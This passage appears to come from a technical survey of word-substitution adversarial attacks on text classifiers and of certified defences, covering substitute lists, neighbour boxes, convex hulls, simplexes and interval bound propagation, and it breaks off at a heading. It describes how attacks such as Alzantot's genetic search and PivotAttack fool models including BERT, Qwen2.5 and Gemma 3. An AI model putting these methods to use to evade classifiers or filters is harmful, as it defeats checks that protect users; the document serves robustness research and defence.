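Much later work took its lists of substitutes from the attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018). The attacker can submit texts and see the predicted probabilities, but knows nothing about the classifier's internals. A genetic algorithm maintains 60 altered copies of a text, favours those closest to fooling the classifier, combines them in pairs and alters the results, for up to 20 rounds.

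Each alteration replaces one word, which the algorithm picks at random, favouring words with many neighbours and skipping articles and prepositions. It finds the word's eight nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance in counter-fitted GloVe vectors and drops any more than 0.5 away. A language model then ranks the remaining words by how well they fit the context, and the algorithm keeps the best four. It inserts whichever of these most raises the probability of the wrong label. Alzantot and colleagues also tried cosine distance and saw no noticeable improvement.

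They tested the attack on film reviews and on SNLI, a task in which a classifier labels whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They allowed changes to at most 20% of the words in a review and 25% of those in an SNLI sentence. The attack caused the classifier to mislabel 97% of 1,000 reviews and 70% of 500 sentence pairs, all of which it had classified correctly before the changes. On average, the attack changed 14.7% of the words in the reviews and 23% in the SNLI sentences. In one negative review, replacing "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters" changed the classifier's label to positive.

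Twenty volunteers then labelled 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. They also compared each altered review with its original on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), giving an average rating of 2.23.

This is good evidence that the attack found real errors, but weaker evidence about the lists of substitutes. The volunteers saw only texts in which at most a fifth of the words had changed. A perturbation set that lets every word change at once contains texts altered far more heavily than these. The volunteers also didn't judge substitutes one by one, and people who do so reject many of them.

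### Fixing the lists in advance

The attack by Alzantot and colleagues computes neighbours and language-model scores from the current altered text, not from the original. It can therefore replace a word and later replace the replacement. With a distance cut-off of 0.5, the result can be up to 1.0 from the original word after two replacements and up to 2.0 after four.

The toy classifier's vectors show how this changes a meaning. Suppose the cut-off is 0.9. "Fine" and "bad" are 1.24 apart, so "bad" cannot replace "fine" directly. But "good" can replace "fine", at distance 0.8, and "bad" can then replace "good", at distance 0.5, so two permitted steps turn "fine" into "bad". Jia and colleagues call this semantic drift.

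Substitute lists that change as the text is edited also make it hard to say what the perturbation set contains. Replacing one word changes the context in which the language model scores substitutes for nearby words, which can permit or forbid some of them. A text then belongs to the set if some sequence of permitted substitutions leads to it, but a certificate needs a set with a simpler description.

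Jia and colleagues computed every list once, from the original text, and allowed at most one replacement per position. They kept the eight nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vectors that fell within a distance cut-off. Any combination of listed words is allowed, and each word can be checked separately against its own list. Jia and colleagues set no limit on the share of words that may change, whereas Huang and colleagues set a maximum number of substitutions per text, which was three during training and ranged from one to six in their tests.

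The context filter changed as well. Let x̃ᵢ be a candidate for position i, and let P be the probability that a language model assigns to a stretch of text. Jia and colleagues keep the candidate if

log P(xᵢ₋₆, …, x̃ᵢ, …, xᵢ₊₆) ≥ log P(xᵢ₋₆, …, xᵢ, …, xᵢ₊₆) − 5.

The window covers six words on each side. If the logarithm is natural, a drop of 5 allows the altered stretch to be up to e⁵ (about 148) times less probable than the original. Alzantot and colleagues used a slower language model, which limited their window to one word on each side. They also kept the four best candidates and dropped the rest, regardless of how well each one fitted.

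Jia and colleagues apply their filter only when they test a classifier. During training, the classifier must handle every neighbour, including those the filter would reject. They wanted it to be robust over a larger set, and not to specialise in the substitutes that one language model scores highly.

The drawback of freezing is that the filter checks each candidate among the original words and never checks combinations. In one review, the attack changed "creepy guy" to "terrifying buddy". "Terrifying guy" and "creepy buddy" are each passable, so both changes can pass the filter, and the perturbation set then also contains "terrifying buddy". The set is manageable because the choice at one position doesn't affect the choices at another, and checking combinations would remove that independence.

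A language model also cannot replace the lookup space, because it measures how probable a text is. "The film was bad" is about as natural a sentence as "the film was good", so a fluency filter is unlikely to remove an antonym from a list of substitutes.

### Why neighbours cannot simply share a vector

Giving all neighbouring words the same vector seems to be an easy way to guarantee robustness. Substituting one for another would not change the classifier's input, so it could not change the prediction. For this to work, the words must fall into classes, because if "good" shares a vector with "nice", and "nice" shares one with "great", then all three share one.

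Jia and colleagues built these classes for their 50,000-word vocabulary. One class contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", so a classifier that gave every word in it the same vector could not distinguish praise from criticism.

This is an extreme case of semantic drift. Counter-fitting pushes "good" and "terrible" apart, but a chain of close neighbours can still connect them. Freezing the lists limits an attacker to the original word's close neighbours. The classifier must then treat each word like its own neighbours, but it can still separate "good" from "terrible" somewhere along the chain.

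### Words that nobody can replace

Of the 30,878 words outside that large class, 24,389 (79%) have no neighbours. They make up nearly half of the whole vocabulary, though this count does not measure how often they occur in reviews. The only option at a position with such a word is the word itself, so a certificate covers that position trivially.

Words missing from the lookup space also have no neighbours, so a classifier can gain certified accuracy by relying on them. Suppose that a certain director's films usually get bad reviews and that the director's surname has no counter-fitted vector. No attack can replace the surname, so training for certification strongly favours relying on it and ignoring words such as "dull" that can change. The classifier's certified accuracy would be high and its certificates valid, even though it had learned which words lack substitutes rather than how to handle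 synonyms.

In their experiments on film reviews, Jia and colleagues prevented the classifier from relying on words outside the lookup vocabulary by deleting them from its input. The classifier can still rely on words that are in the vocabulary but have no neighbours within the cut-off, and training favours this for the same reason. When two papers report certified accuracy, it is therefore also worth comparing the share of positions where the original word is the only option.

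### Dictionaries and masked language models

A dictionary can supply substitutes without word vectors. WordNet groups words into sets of synonyms, one for each sense, so antonyms should not appear among the substitutes. The difficulty is choosing the right sense. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example "I highly recommend it". WordNet's only synonym for "recommend" in the sense of expressing a good opinion is "commend". For the sense of pushing for something, it lists "urge" and "advocate". A program that merges the two sets can produce "I highly urge it".

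Researchers examined 26,600 substitutions made by PWWS, an attack that takes its candidates from WordNet, in texts that fooled a news classifier. Only about 20% of the substitutes matched the sense of the original word, while 75% belonged to a different sense. Nearly 4% were other forms of the same word, such as a verb in a different tense, which usually made the sentence ungrammatical. An automatic tool identified each word's sense, so the exact shares depend on its accuracy.

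PPDB has broader coverage than a hand-made dictionary, and its relation labels help to exclude antonyms. A part-of-speech filter can limit the list to substitutes that are the same part of speech as the original, which would remove "afford" from the list for "expensive". If the filter's categories also distinguish tenses and plurals, it removes "recommends" from the list for "recommend". It can't separate the different senses of "recommend", since "commend" and "urge" are both verbs.

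HowNet describes each word by sememes, which are basic units of meaning. In attacks that use HowNet, the substitutes are words with matching sememes. As with WordNet, the quality of a substitute list depends on human annotation rather than on which words occur together in text.

A masked language model, such as BERT, predicts missing words from the rest of the sentence, so an attacker can hide a word and use the model's k most probable predictions as candidate substitutes. In a variant called reconstruction, the attacker leaves the word visible and takes the model's most probable outputs for that position. Both methods produce candidates that fit the context, and neither needs a separate lookup vocabulary. But a word can fit the context and still mean something different, for the same reason that antonyms lie close together in ordinary word vectors.

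Chiang and Lee compared these methods with counter-fitted neighbours. For words that an attack had replaced in news texts, they drew up lists of 30 candidates and used WordNet to sort the candidates by type. The table gives the average number of each type per list.

| Source | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, other sense | Antonym | Form of the same word | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted neighbours | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
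| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Counter-fitted vectors did best, but on average only 1.23 of their 30 candidates were WordNet synonyms. A larger share of the candidates may be usable if the list keeps only the nearest eight. Because those eight are a subset of the 30, they could include at most 1.23 WordNet synonyms on average for the same words.

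The last column may include some acceptable substitutes, because WordNet does not record them all and no human judges went through the 27 or more "other" words per list. Chiang and Lee consider most of these words unrelated to the original. They found no antonyms in the counter-fitted lists partly because Mrkšić and colleagues had used WordNet's antonyms to push words apart, and Chiang and Lee also used WordNet to look for antonyms. Both steps could miss an antonym that WordNet does not record.

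### What cut-offs and filters remove

Chiang and Lee tested whether a stricter distance cut-off would leave only good substitutes. They measured how well cosine similarity in counter-fitted vectors separates synonyms in the right sense from other kinds of word. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1.0 means perfect separation and random guessing scores about 0.5.

| Right-sense synonyms against | Score |
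|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in another sense | 0.627 |
| Forms of the same word | 0.433 |

A cut-off therefore removes antonyms and unrelated words fairly reliably. It hardly distinguishes one sense of a word from another, because each word has a single vector for all its senses. The score below 0.5 for forms of the same word means that "recommends" tends to be closer to "recommend" than a true synonym is. Tightening the cut-off then removes synonyms first and leaves other forms of the same word, which make the sentence ungrammatical.

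Many attacks also filter whole sentences by converting the original and altered texts into one vector each and requiring the cosine similarity between them to reach a threshold, typically 0.85 or lower. Chiang and Lee tested a widely used sentence encoder and found that the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or more when up to ten words were replaced with random common ones. Antonyms lowered it about as much as synonyms did. The encoder responds mainly to how many words two texts share, and substitution attacks leave most words unchanged.

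Grammar checkers also miss errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which the open-source checker LanguageTool found no errors, and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to a wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of only 0.97 errors per text. Tight cut-offs favour other forms of the same word, so an attack that combines a tight cut-off with this checker tends to produce the mistakes that the checker misses.

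### Vectors trained on the classification task

A classifier's own word vectors may seem a natural place to look for substitutes, especially after training. Training on labels moves words apart when they indicate different labels, as happened with "good" and "bad" in experiments by Miyato and colleagues, so it removes some antonyms from the candidates without a dictionary.

Such vectors group words by their effect on the label, whether or not the words are synonyms. In a space trained on film reviews, "moving" and "hilarious" may be close together because both indicate praise, although neither can replace the other. A more serious problem is that a robustness test over these lists is partly circular, because the lists already favour words with similar effects on the label.

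As an extreme case, let the lookup distance between two words be the difference between their scores under the toy classifier. "Good" scores 0.1. With any cut-off below 0.1, every word on its list has a score above zero, so the classifier is robust at "good" whatever the words mean. Now suppose the classifier wrongly gives "superb" a score of −0.3. A robustness test should catch this kind of error, but "superb" is left off the list because it lies 0.4 from "good".

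Real task-trained vectors have hundreds of dimensions and determine the label less directly, so the effect is weaker. It still makes classifiers difficult to compare, because each would have its own perturbation set, which would change with further training. A fixed lookup space avoids both problems. Jia and colleagues let training adjust their classifier's input vectors but keep the substitute lists fixed, so training cannot improve the result by moving a difficult synonym out of range.

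### Neighbour lists in 2026

Ten years after counter-fitting appeared, researchers still build their lists in much the same way. Bouri and colleagues use the eight nearest neighbours within a Euclidean distance of 0.5, the values that Alzantot and colleagues chose in 2018. They say that they look up neighbours in GloVe, but not whether the vectors are counter-fitted. This matters because the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in ordinary GloVe include "cheaper" and "inexpensive".

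Their tests use three attacks, which draw substitutes from WordNet, counter-fitted vectors and HowNet respectively. This is a useful check on whether robustness carries over to words that the defender did not list. However, the attacks and the certificate cover different sets. The certificate covers only the eight neighbours, so an error caused by a WordNet synonym outside that set would not prove it wrong.

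*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes an attack that works even if the attacker sees only the predicted label. The attack looks for a small group of words that the prediction depends on and replaces them. The candidates for each word are its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity in counter-fitted vectors. The attack chooses the candidate that keeps the sentence vector closest to the original, and it limits the share of words that can be changed. Its targets include BERT and the recent language models Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, so word lists built from 2016 vectors are now used to test models that represent words in an entirely different way.

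*HQA-VLAttack* (2026) describes an attack on models that process images and text together. Its substitutes for a word are all those whose cosine similarity to the original in counter-fitted vectors exceeds a threshold, rather than a fixed number k. Common words with many close neighbours therefore get long lists, and isolated words get short ones. If a word has no counter-fitted vector, a masked language model supplies the substitutes. Names and rare terms can then change too, so a classifier cannot rely on them staying the same, but their lists lack the protection against antonyms that counter-fitting provides.

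## Enclosing the substitutes in a box, a convex hull or a simplex

The lists of substitutes allow too many texts to check one by one, so a certificate usually covers a continuous region around the vectors of the listed words. Most verification tools require such a region, typically given as a lower and an upper limit for each number that enters the network.

### The neighbour box

The neighbour box of a word is the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the vectors of its neighbour set. The sides of such a box run parallel to the coordinate axes, so each coordinate has its own interval. Jia and colleagues compute the limits for position i and coordinate j as

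ℓᵢⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ and uᵢⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ,

where w runs over the allowed words S(x, i) and φ(w)ⱼ is the j-th number in the vector of w.

For the toy list good, nice, fine and great, the first coordinates are 0, 0.6, 0 and 0.8, and the second coordinates are 0, 0, −0.8 and 0.6, so the box is [0, 0.8] × [−0.8, 0.6]. Each limit comes from a listed word, but the limits can come from different words. For example, the corner (0, 0.6) combines the first coordinate of "good" with the second coordinate of "great", and no word has that vector.

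La Malfa and colleagues write the neighbour box as

B(w) = BB(E(NN_k(w))).

NN_k(w) is the set of the k words closest to w, E turns them into vectors, and BB returns the minimum bounding box of those vectors. They find neighbours using the classifier's own word vectors, which they train on the sentiment task, but they note that the box can enclose any set of words. In their experiments, they preferred the box to the epsilon ball because k was easier to interpret and tune than ε, and verification took less time. Most of their examples use k between 8 and 27, but one uses 375.

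To get a region for a whole text, they let each word's vector move within its own box. Some words may have to stay fixed, so let K be the set of fixed positions. The region is then

B_K(t) = {(x′₁, …, x′ₗ) : x′ᵢ = E(wᵢ) if i is in K, and x′ᵢ ∈ B(wᵢ) otherwise}.

If K is empty, this is the product B(w₁) × … × B(wₗ). A product of boxes is also a box, so its description is short. For a 200-word review with 300 numbers per word, the box is described by 60,000 intervals, or 120,000 endpoints, no matter how many texts the lists allow.

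The box is only guaranteed to contain the original text if each word is in its own neighbour set. Suppose the list for "great" has only "good", "nice" and "fine". Their box is [0, 0.6] × [−0.8, 0], which doesn't contain "great" at (0.8, 0.6). A proof over this box would cover the three substitutes but not the original text. The box for "fine" also excludes the original word if the list leaves it out, while "good" and "nice" happen to lie inside the boxes of their substitutes. In 300 dimensions, a single coordinate outside its interval is enough to exclude the original word.

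Jia and colleagues avoid the problem by including the original word in S(x, i). In La Malfa and colleagues' notation, w is at distance zero from itself, so NN_k(w), read literally, contains w and k − 1 substitutes. But many nearest-neighbour programs leave out the query word, so anyone reimplementing the box should check whether w is included.

### Comparing the box with the ball and the hull

The convex hull of a set of vectors consists of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. In the plane, it is the shape a rubber band would take around the points. For the four toy words, it is a quadrilateral with the words at its corners. The line from "good" to "nice" divides it into two triangles with areas 0.24 and 0.18, so the hull has area 0.42.

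The neighbour box has area 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12. An l2 ball around "good" must have radius 1 to reach "great", so its area is π, or about 3.14. The table also shows the lowest score that the toy classifier, f(x) = 0.1 + 0.75·x₁ − x₂, gives to any point in each region.

| Region | Area | Contains "bad" | Contains "long" | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 ball of radius 1 | 3.14 | yes | no | −1.15 |
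| Neighbour box | 1.12 | yes | yes | −0.5 |
| Convex hull | 0.42 | no | no | 0.1 |

The box is much smaller than the ball but does not lie inside it. "Long", at (0.75, −0.75), is 1.06 away from "good", so it is just outside the ball, but both of its coordinates fall within the box's intervals. A certificate over either set therefore doesn't imply one over the other. An l∞ ball, however, is an axis-aligned box, so if it contains all the listed words, it also contains the neighbour box.

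The list of substitutes excludes "bad" because the words were looked up in a separate space, but the box is built in the classifier's own space and, like the ball, contains "bad". No classifier that labels every word correctly can therefore be robust over the box.

The hull does better here because it happens to contain no unlisted word and because the classifier is linear. With a linear classifier, the score of a weighted average of words is the same weighted average of their scores. No point in the hull can therefore score below the lowest-scoring listed word, so checking the hull is equivalent to checking the list. Real networks are not linear, and their lowest score in the hull may lie between the words.

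For a whole text, the product of the hulls at each position is the smallest convex region that contains every text the lists allow. The product of the boxes contains this region and is usually much larger.

The difference is larger in real vector spaces than the toy areas suggest. A neighbour set of nine words spans at most eight dimensions, so its hull has no volume in a 300-dimensional space, whereas the box has positive volume unless all nine words have the same value in some coordinate. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) object to the box in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, arguing that the unnecessary space it captures can grow exponentially with the dimension of the word vectors.

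The box remains the default because it is easier to compute with. Casadio and colleagues give the complexity of constructing a convex hull around p points in m dimensions as O(p^(m/2)), compared with O(m) for a box, and add that every verifier supports boxes. Finding each coordinate's minimum and maximum for the box also requires reading all p vectors once.

### Making the box fit more tightly

An axis-aligned box fits badly if the word vectors lie along a diagonal. One remedy is to rotate the vectors before drawing the box. Casadio and colleagues do this for groups of similar sentences, representing each sentence by a single vector. They put the vectors into a matrix, one per row, and use singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the vectors vary most. They then rotate the vectors to line these directions up with the axes.

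For the four toy words, the method rotates the axes by 45 degrees. The rotated box has area 0.88 instead of 1.12 and contains neither "bad" nor "long". The proof still narrowly fails, because one corner of the box lies at (0.7, 0.7) in the original coordinates, where the classifier's score is −0.075.

A classifier can also learn a suitable transformation. Jia and colleagues pass each fixed GloVe vector through a trainable layer, which applies a linear transformation and replaces negative results with zero. They draw the box around the layer's outputs, so training can arrange the words to fit an axis-aligned box well. Suppose instead that the layer leaves negative results unchanged, keeps x₁ and replaces x₂ with x₂ − 0.75·x₁. The four words move to (0, 0), (0.6, −0.45), (0, −0.8) and (0.8, 0), and their box is [0, 0.8] × [−0.8, 0]. This box has an area of 0.64 and excludes "bad" and "long".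 The classifier's lowest score in the box is 0.1, so the proof succeeds.

The order of the steps affects the size of the box. If the program draws the box around the original vectors and then bounds the layer's outputs, the second interval grows from [−0.8, 0] to [−1.4, 0.6], and both unlisted words are inside the box again. The program can draw the box after any step that treats each word separately, but Jia and colleagues note that it must do so before the network combines information from different words.

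In the original coordinates, the tighter box is a slanted parallelogram, which is a simple zonotope. A zonotope consists of all points c + Σλᵢgᵢ, where c is the centre, the vectors gᵢ are the generators and each λᵢ lies between −1 and 1. Here the centre is (0.4, −0.1) and the generators are (0.4, 0.3) and (0, 0.4). An axis-aligned box is a zonotope whose generators are parallel to the axes. Casadio and colleagues give the complexity of constructing a zonotope as O(m·p), where p is the number of generators. They consider zonotopes a promising compromise between boxes and hulls, but most leading verifiers do not accept them.

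Casadio and colleagues also remove unwanted points by shrinking the box. For each point of the wrong class, their algorithm finds the nearer face in every dimension and counts how many wanted points the box would lose if that face moved past the unwanted one. It then moves the face that loses the fewest. In the toy box, raising the lower limit of x₁ above 0.3 would remove "bad" but also "good" and "fine". Reducing the upper limit of x₂ below 0.4 would remove "bad" and lose only "great", so the algorithm does that. The resulting box no longer contains the full list, so a proof over it does not cover replacing "good" with "great".

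Another of their methods divides the points into clusters and draws a separate box around each. This works well if each sentence is a single vector. If each word has its own vector, the number of regions multiplies with each position, as the number of texts does, so two boxes at each of ten positions give 1,024 combinations.

### Moving around inside the hull

Dong and colleagues set three requirements for a region. It should include every allowed substitute, exclude as much else as possible, and be continuous and convex so that a program can search it with gradients. The convex hull is by definition the smallest convex region that contains every allowed substitute, and they call it the theoretical optimum. It is optimal only among convex regions, because the list of substitutes is itself smaller.

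Searching a hull can be awkward. A standard gradient search takes a step and then, if it has left the region, projects the point back to the nearest place inside. For a hull, this requires a description of its boundary, which changes whenever training moves the word vectors. Dong and colleagues avoid the projection by searching over weights. If position i has T allowed words with vectors v₁, …, v_T, any point in the hull has the form

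v̂ᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·vⱼ, with wᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = 1.

To satisfy the two conditions automatically, they compute the weights from unrestricted numbers ŵᵢⱼ:

wᵢⱼ = exp(ŵᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(ŵᵢₖ).

This formula, known as softmax, always gives positive weights that sum to 1, so the search can change the numbers ŵᵢⱼ freely and the resulting point stays in the hull. The point can come arbitrarily close to a single word but never reaches it, because no softmax weight is exactly zero.

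Most points in the hull are still not words. Equal weights on the four toy words give (0.35, −0.05), which belongs to none of them. A weight of 0.94 on "great" and 0.02 on each of the others gives (0.764, 0.548), which is only 0.063 from "great". An attacker could not type either point, but the second is close to a word the attacker could type.

Dong and colleagues therefore steer the search towards sparse weights, which put nearly all the weight on one word. They measure how spread out the weights are by their entropy,

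H(wᵢ) = −Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·log wᵢⱼ,

which is zero if one word has all the weight and largest if all words have the same weight. For the two sets of weights above, it is 1.39 and 0.29. The search then maximises the classifier's loss minus α times the average entropy over all positions. A larger α favours points near real words, even if the loss is higher somewhere between them. The penalty changes where the search tends to end, not the region itself, and the method gives no certificate because a gradient search may miss the worst point.

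Random sampling is another way to explore the hull. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020) draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Its parameters, also written α but unrelated to the penalty above, control how far a sample tends to be from a single word. Nearly all the weight falls on one randomly chosen word as the parameters approach zero, and every sample approaches the plain average of the listed vectors as they grow equally large. Training can then refine a sample with gradient steps, using the same softmax formula to keep it in the hull.

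Zhou and colleagues take a weighted average of their classifier's predictions over random samples from the hulls of the words in the text it receives. If an attacker has replaced "good" with "great", the samples come from the hull of "great", which may overlap little with the hull of "good". For training, they therefore also enlarge each word's hull to include the neighbours of its neighbours. These more distant words get, on average, less than half the weight of the direct neighbours, because including them slightly reduces accuracy on unaltered texts.

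The larger hull brings back some of the semantic drift that fixed lists prevent. In the earlier example with a cut-off of 0.9, "bad" is a neighbour of a neighbour of "fine", so the enlarged hull for "fine" contains it. Zhou and colleagues assume that every point in the original hull preserves the text's meaning. The geometry does not guarantee this, because an unlisted word can lie between two synonyms.

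Other training methods use the same kind of weights but choose them differently. *Less is More* (2023) uses word frequencies instead of the gradient and shifts weight towards substitutes that make the text's words, or short sequences of words, rarer.

### Limiting how many words change

The regions described so far allow every word to change at once. Huang and colleagues instead allow at most δ substitutions per text, which better matches an attacker who wants the changes to go unnoticed. An axis-aligned box cannot represent this limit.

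The smallest box around all texts that differ from the original in at most one word (δ = 1) is the same as the box with no limit on the number of changed words. The one-word changes already include every allowed substitute at each position, so each coordinate has the same minimum and maximum in both cases. The box for δ = 1 therefore also contains texts in which every word has changed.

Results from Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, fit this argument. They certified a recurrent network on short film-review texts with interval bound propagation, which works with a lower and an upper bound for each number. The certified accuracy was 78.2% at every limit from one to six substitutions.

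Huang and colleagues use a different shape. Let x₀ be the vector of the whole original text, formed by joining its word vectors, and let p⁽¹⁾, …, p⁽ᴹ⁾ be the vectors of the M texts that differ from it by exactly one substitution. For δ = 1, their region is the convex hull of x₀ and these M points. For a larger limit, they stretch the hull away from x₀ by a factor of δ, which gives the vertices

z⁽⁰⁾ = x₀ and z⁽ᵐ⁾ = x₀ + δ·(p⁽ᵐ⁾ − x₀).

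They call the result a simplex, which is a shape with one more vertex than it has dimensions, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron. The name is a little imprecise because several substitutes for one word may lie in the same plane, as they do in the toy vocabulary.

The proof that this region covers every allowed text is short. Take a text x′ with s substitutions at different positions, where s is at most δ. Each substitution changes a separate block of coordinates, so the changes add up:

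x′ = x₀ + Σ(p⁽ᵐ⁾ − x₀),

where the sum runs over the s substitutions. Since p⁽ᵐ⁾ − x₀ = (z⁽ᵐ⁾ − x₀)/δ, this is the same as

x′ = (1 − s/δ)·x₀ + Σ(1/δ)·z⁽ᵐ⁾.

The weights are non-negative because s is at most δ, and they sum to 1. The text x′ is therefore a weighted average of the vertices and lies in the simplex.

The simplex has M + 1 vertices for any δ, because a larger δ only moves the vertices further out. The number of texts, however, grows quickly with δ. On a collection of film-review sentences, Huang and colleagues count at most 49 variants of a sentence with one word substitution allowed, 674 with two and 5,136 with three. For typing errors, the maximum rises from 206 with one error to 1,436,026 with three.

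For example, suppose the text is "good good", the only substitute for "good" is "nice", and we plot only the first coordinate of each word. The original text is at (0, 0), the two texts with one substitution are at (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6), and "nice nice" is at (0.6, 0.6). The box is the square with these four points as corners, and its area is 0.36. For δ = 1, the simplex is the triangle with corners at the first three points. Its area is 0.18, and it excludes "nice nice". For δ = 2, the triangle's corners are (0, 0), (1.2, 0) and (0, 1.2). It includes "nice nice", at the midpoint of its longest side, but its area is 0.72, twice that of the box.

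### How far the simplex overshoots

The corner at (1.2, 0) corresponds to a text whose first word is twice as far from "good" as "nice" is. No such word is on the list, and the simplex contains this point only because the hull must be stretched to include the texts with two substitutions.

If only one word changes, the simplex allows any point in that word's hull stretched by a factor of δ. For "good" with all three synonyms, the area rises from 0.42 to 1.68 at δ = 2, exceeding the neighbour box's 1.12. At δ = 3, the area is 3.78 and the region includes "long". "Bad" stays outside at every δ because the hull doesn't extend from "good" in that direction.

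A small example shows the effect on a proof. A classifier scores a text by starting from 0.1 and adding 0.75·x₁ − x₂ for each word. "Good" and "great" each contribute 0, "nice" contributes 0.45 and "fine" contributes 0.8, so the text "fine, nice, nice" scores 1.8. If any of the four words can replace any other, a single replacement lowers the score most by changing "fine" to "good" or "great", which lowers it by 0.8. Replacing either "nice" lowers it by at most 0.45. The table shows the lowest score over the allowed texts and over each region.

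| Limit δ | Allowed texts | Simplex | Product of hulls | Product of boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | −1.7 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.1 | −1.7 |

With one substitution, the simplex gives the exact answer. With two, it counts the most damaging change twice, although that change can occur at only one position. With three, the proof fails on a text that the classifier always labels correctly. The product of hulls ignores the limit on substitutions but never counts a change more than once, so it is the better choice when δ is close to the number of words that can change.

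The size of the simplex also depends on how far apart the substitutes are in the classifier's vector space. Huang and colleagues could verify few texts on networks that they had not trained for verification, and they suspected that widely spaced vertices were the reason. They took their substitutes from the Paraphrase Database, so they could change the classifier's word vectors without changing the substitute lists. When they replaced ordinary GloVe vectors with counter-fitted ones, which place synonyms closer together, the number of verified texts rose by up to 33.2%. Accuracy on unaltered texts fell slightly.

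### Enforcing the limit exactly

Xu and colleagues limit the number of substitutions without stretching the shape that encloses the substitutes. Their verification method first computes a linear function of the word vectors that never exceeds the network's score, then finds the function's lowest value over texts with at most δ substitutions. Because each word contributes separately to a linear function, the method does not have to try every combination of substitutions.

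Let b be the function's constant, let cᵢ be the contribution of the original word at position i, and let rᵢ be the lowest contribution of any substitute there. Let g(i, j) be the lowest total over the first i positions with exactly j words replaced. Then g(i, 0) = b + c₁ + … + cᵢ, and otherwise

g(i, j) = min(g(i−1, j) + cᵢ, g(i−1, j−1) + rᵢ).

The first option keeps the word at position i, and the second replaces it and uses up one substitution. For a text of n words, the answer is the smallest of g(n, 0), …, g(n, δ). This technique is called dynamic programming, and it builds the solution to a large problem from the solutions to smaller ones. Here it needs about n·δ steps.

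For "fine, nice, nice", the constant is 0.1, the contributions are 0.8, 0.45 and 0.45, and the best replacement always contributes 0. The recursion gives g(3, 1) = 1.0, g(3, 2) = 0.55 and g(3, 3) = 0.1, which match the true values in the table.

For a real network, only this last step is exact, because the linear function may lie well below the network's true score. Even so, the share of texts that can be certified falls as more words are allowed to change. On a transformer with no special training for robustness, Xu and colleagues certified 65.0% of the test texts when one word could change, 51.2% with two and 38.7% with six.

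## Certifying and training a classifier over the chosen region

Proving that a classifier is robust over a box or a simplex requires a bound on its score across the whole region. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way to get one. It starts with the box around the word vectors and computes lower and upper bounds on each layer's values from the bounds on the previous layer. Researchers had already used IBP on image classifiers when Jia et al. and Huang et al. applied it to text in 2019.

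### How interval bounds pass through a network

An affine step multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds a constant, z = a·x + b. If every coordinate of x lies between the matching entries of ℓ and u, then z lies between μ − r and μ + r, where

μ = a·(ℓ + u)/2 + b and r = |a|·(u − ℓ)/2,

and |a| is the list of weights without their minus signs. The value μ is the output at the centre of the box, and r is the furthest the output can move from it.

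The toy classifier, f(x) = 0.1 + 0.75·x₁ − x₂, is a single affine step. The neighbour box of "good" is [0, 0.8] × [−0.8, 0.6], centred at (0.4, −0.1). The output at the centre is μ = 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5. The box extends 0.4 from its centre in the first coordinate and 0.7 in the second, so r = 0.75·0.4 + 0.7 = 1. The score therefore lies between −0.5 and 1.5.

A monotone activation is a function that never decreases, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. IBP applies the function to both ends of the interval, so ReLU turns [−0.5, 1.5] into [0, 1.5].

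Some networks also multiply two numbers that both depend on the text, as an LSTM does when a gate scales a signal. The largest and smallest products always occur at the ends of the two intervals, so IBP computes the four products of their endpoints and keeps the extremes. For a gate between 0.2 and 0.9 and a signal between −0.5 and 1.5, the four products are −0.1, 0.3, −0.45 and 1.35, which gives the interval [−0.45, 1.35].

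Jia and colleagues worked out this rule for text networks, along with one for softmax, which attention layers use to give each word a weight. A word's weight is largest when its own score is at its upper bound and the others are at their lower bounds, and smallest in the opposite case.

### Why the order of the steps matters

The interval from −0.5 to 1.5 contains zero, so IBP cannot certify the toy classifier over the box. Scoring only the four listed words gives 0.1, 0.55, 0.9 and 0.1. These scores span the interval [0.1, 0.9], so the same classifier can be certified over the same list. IBP failed because of the box's corner (0, 0.6), which belongs to no word.

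Training the classifier's weights cannot solve this problem while the vectors are fixed, because any model certified positive over the whole box must label "bad" positive. Either the vectors have to change or the program has to draw the box later.

The learned word layer of Jia and colleagues does both, because it transforms each word's vector before the program draws the box. When they removed the layer, or kept it but drew the box around the original vectors, they could not train a convolutional network (CNN) to a certified accuracy above 52.2% on their development reviews. When they applied the layer before drawing the box, the CNN reached 72.5%.

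They also measured the boxes directly, dividing each side's length by the spread of that coordinate across the vocabulary. After certified training, the layer shortened the average side for 78.2% of words with neighbours, compared with 54.5% after ordinary training, so most of the effect came from the training objective.

Huang and colleagues similarly postpone replacing the simplex with a box. They pass every vertex of the simplex through the network's first layer, then take the minimum and maximum of each output. These first bounds are exact for each output separately, because an affine function reaches its extremes over a simplex at the vertices and a monotone activation preserves their order. They compute the bounds for later layers from the resulting box.

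### Training on the worst case

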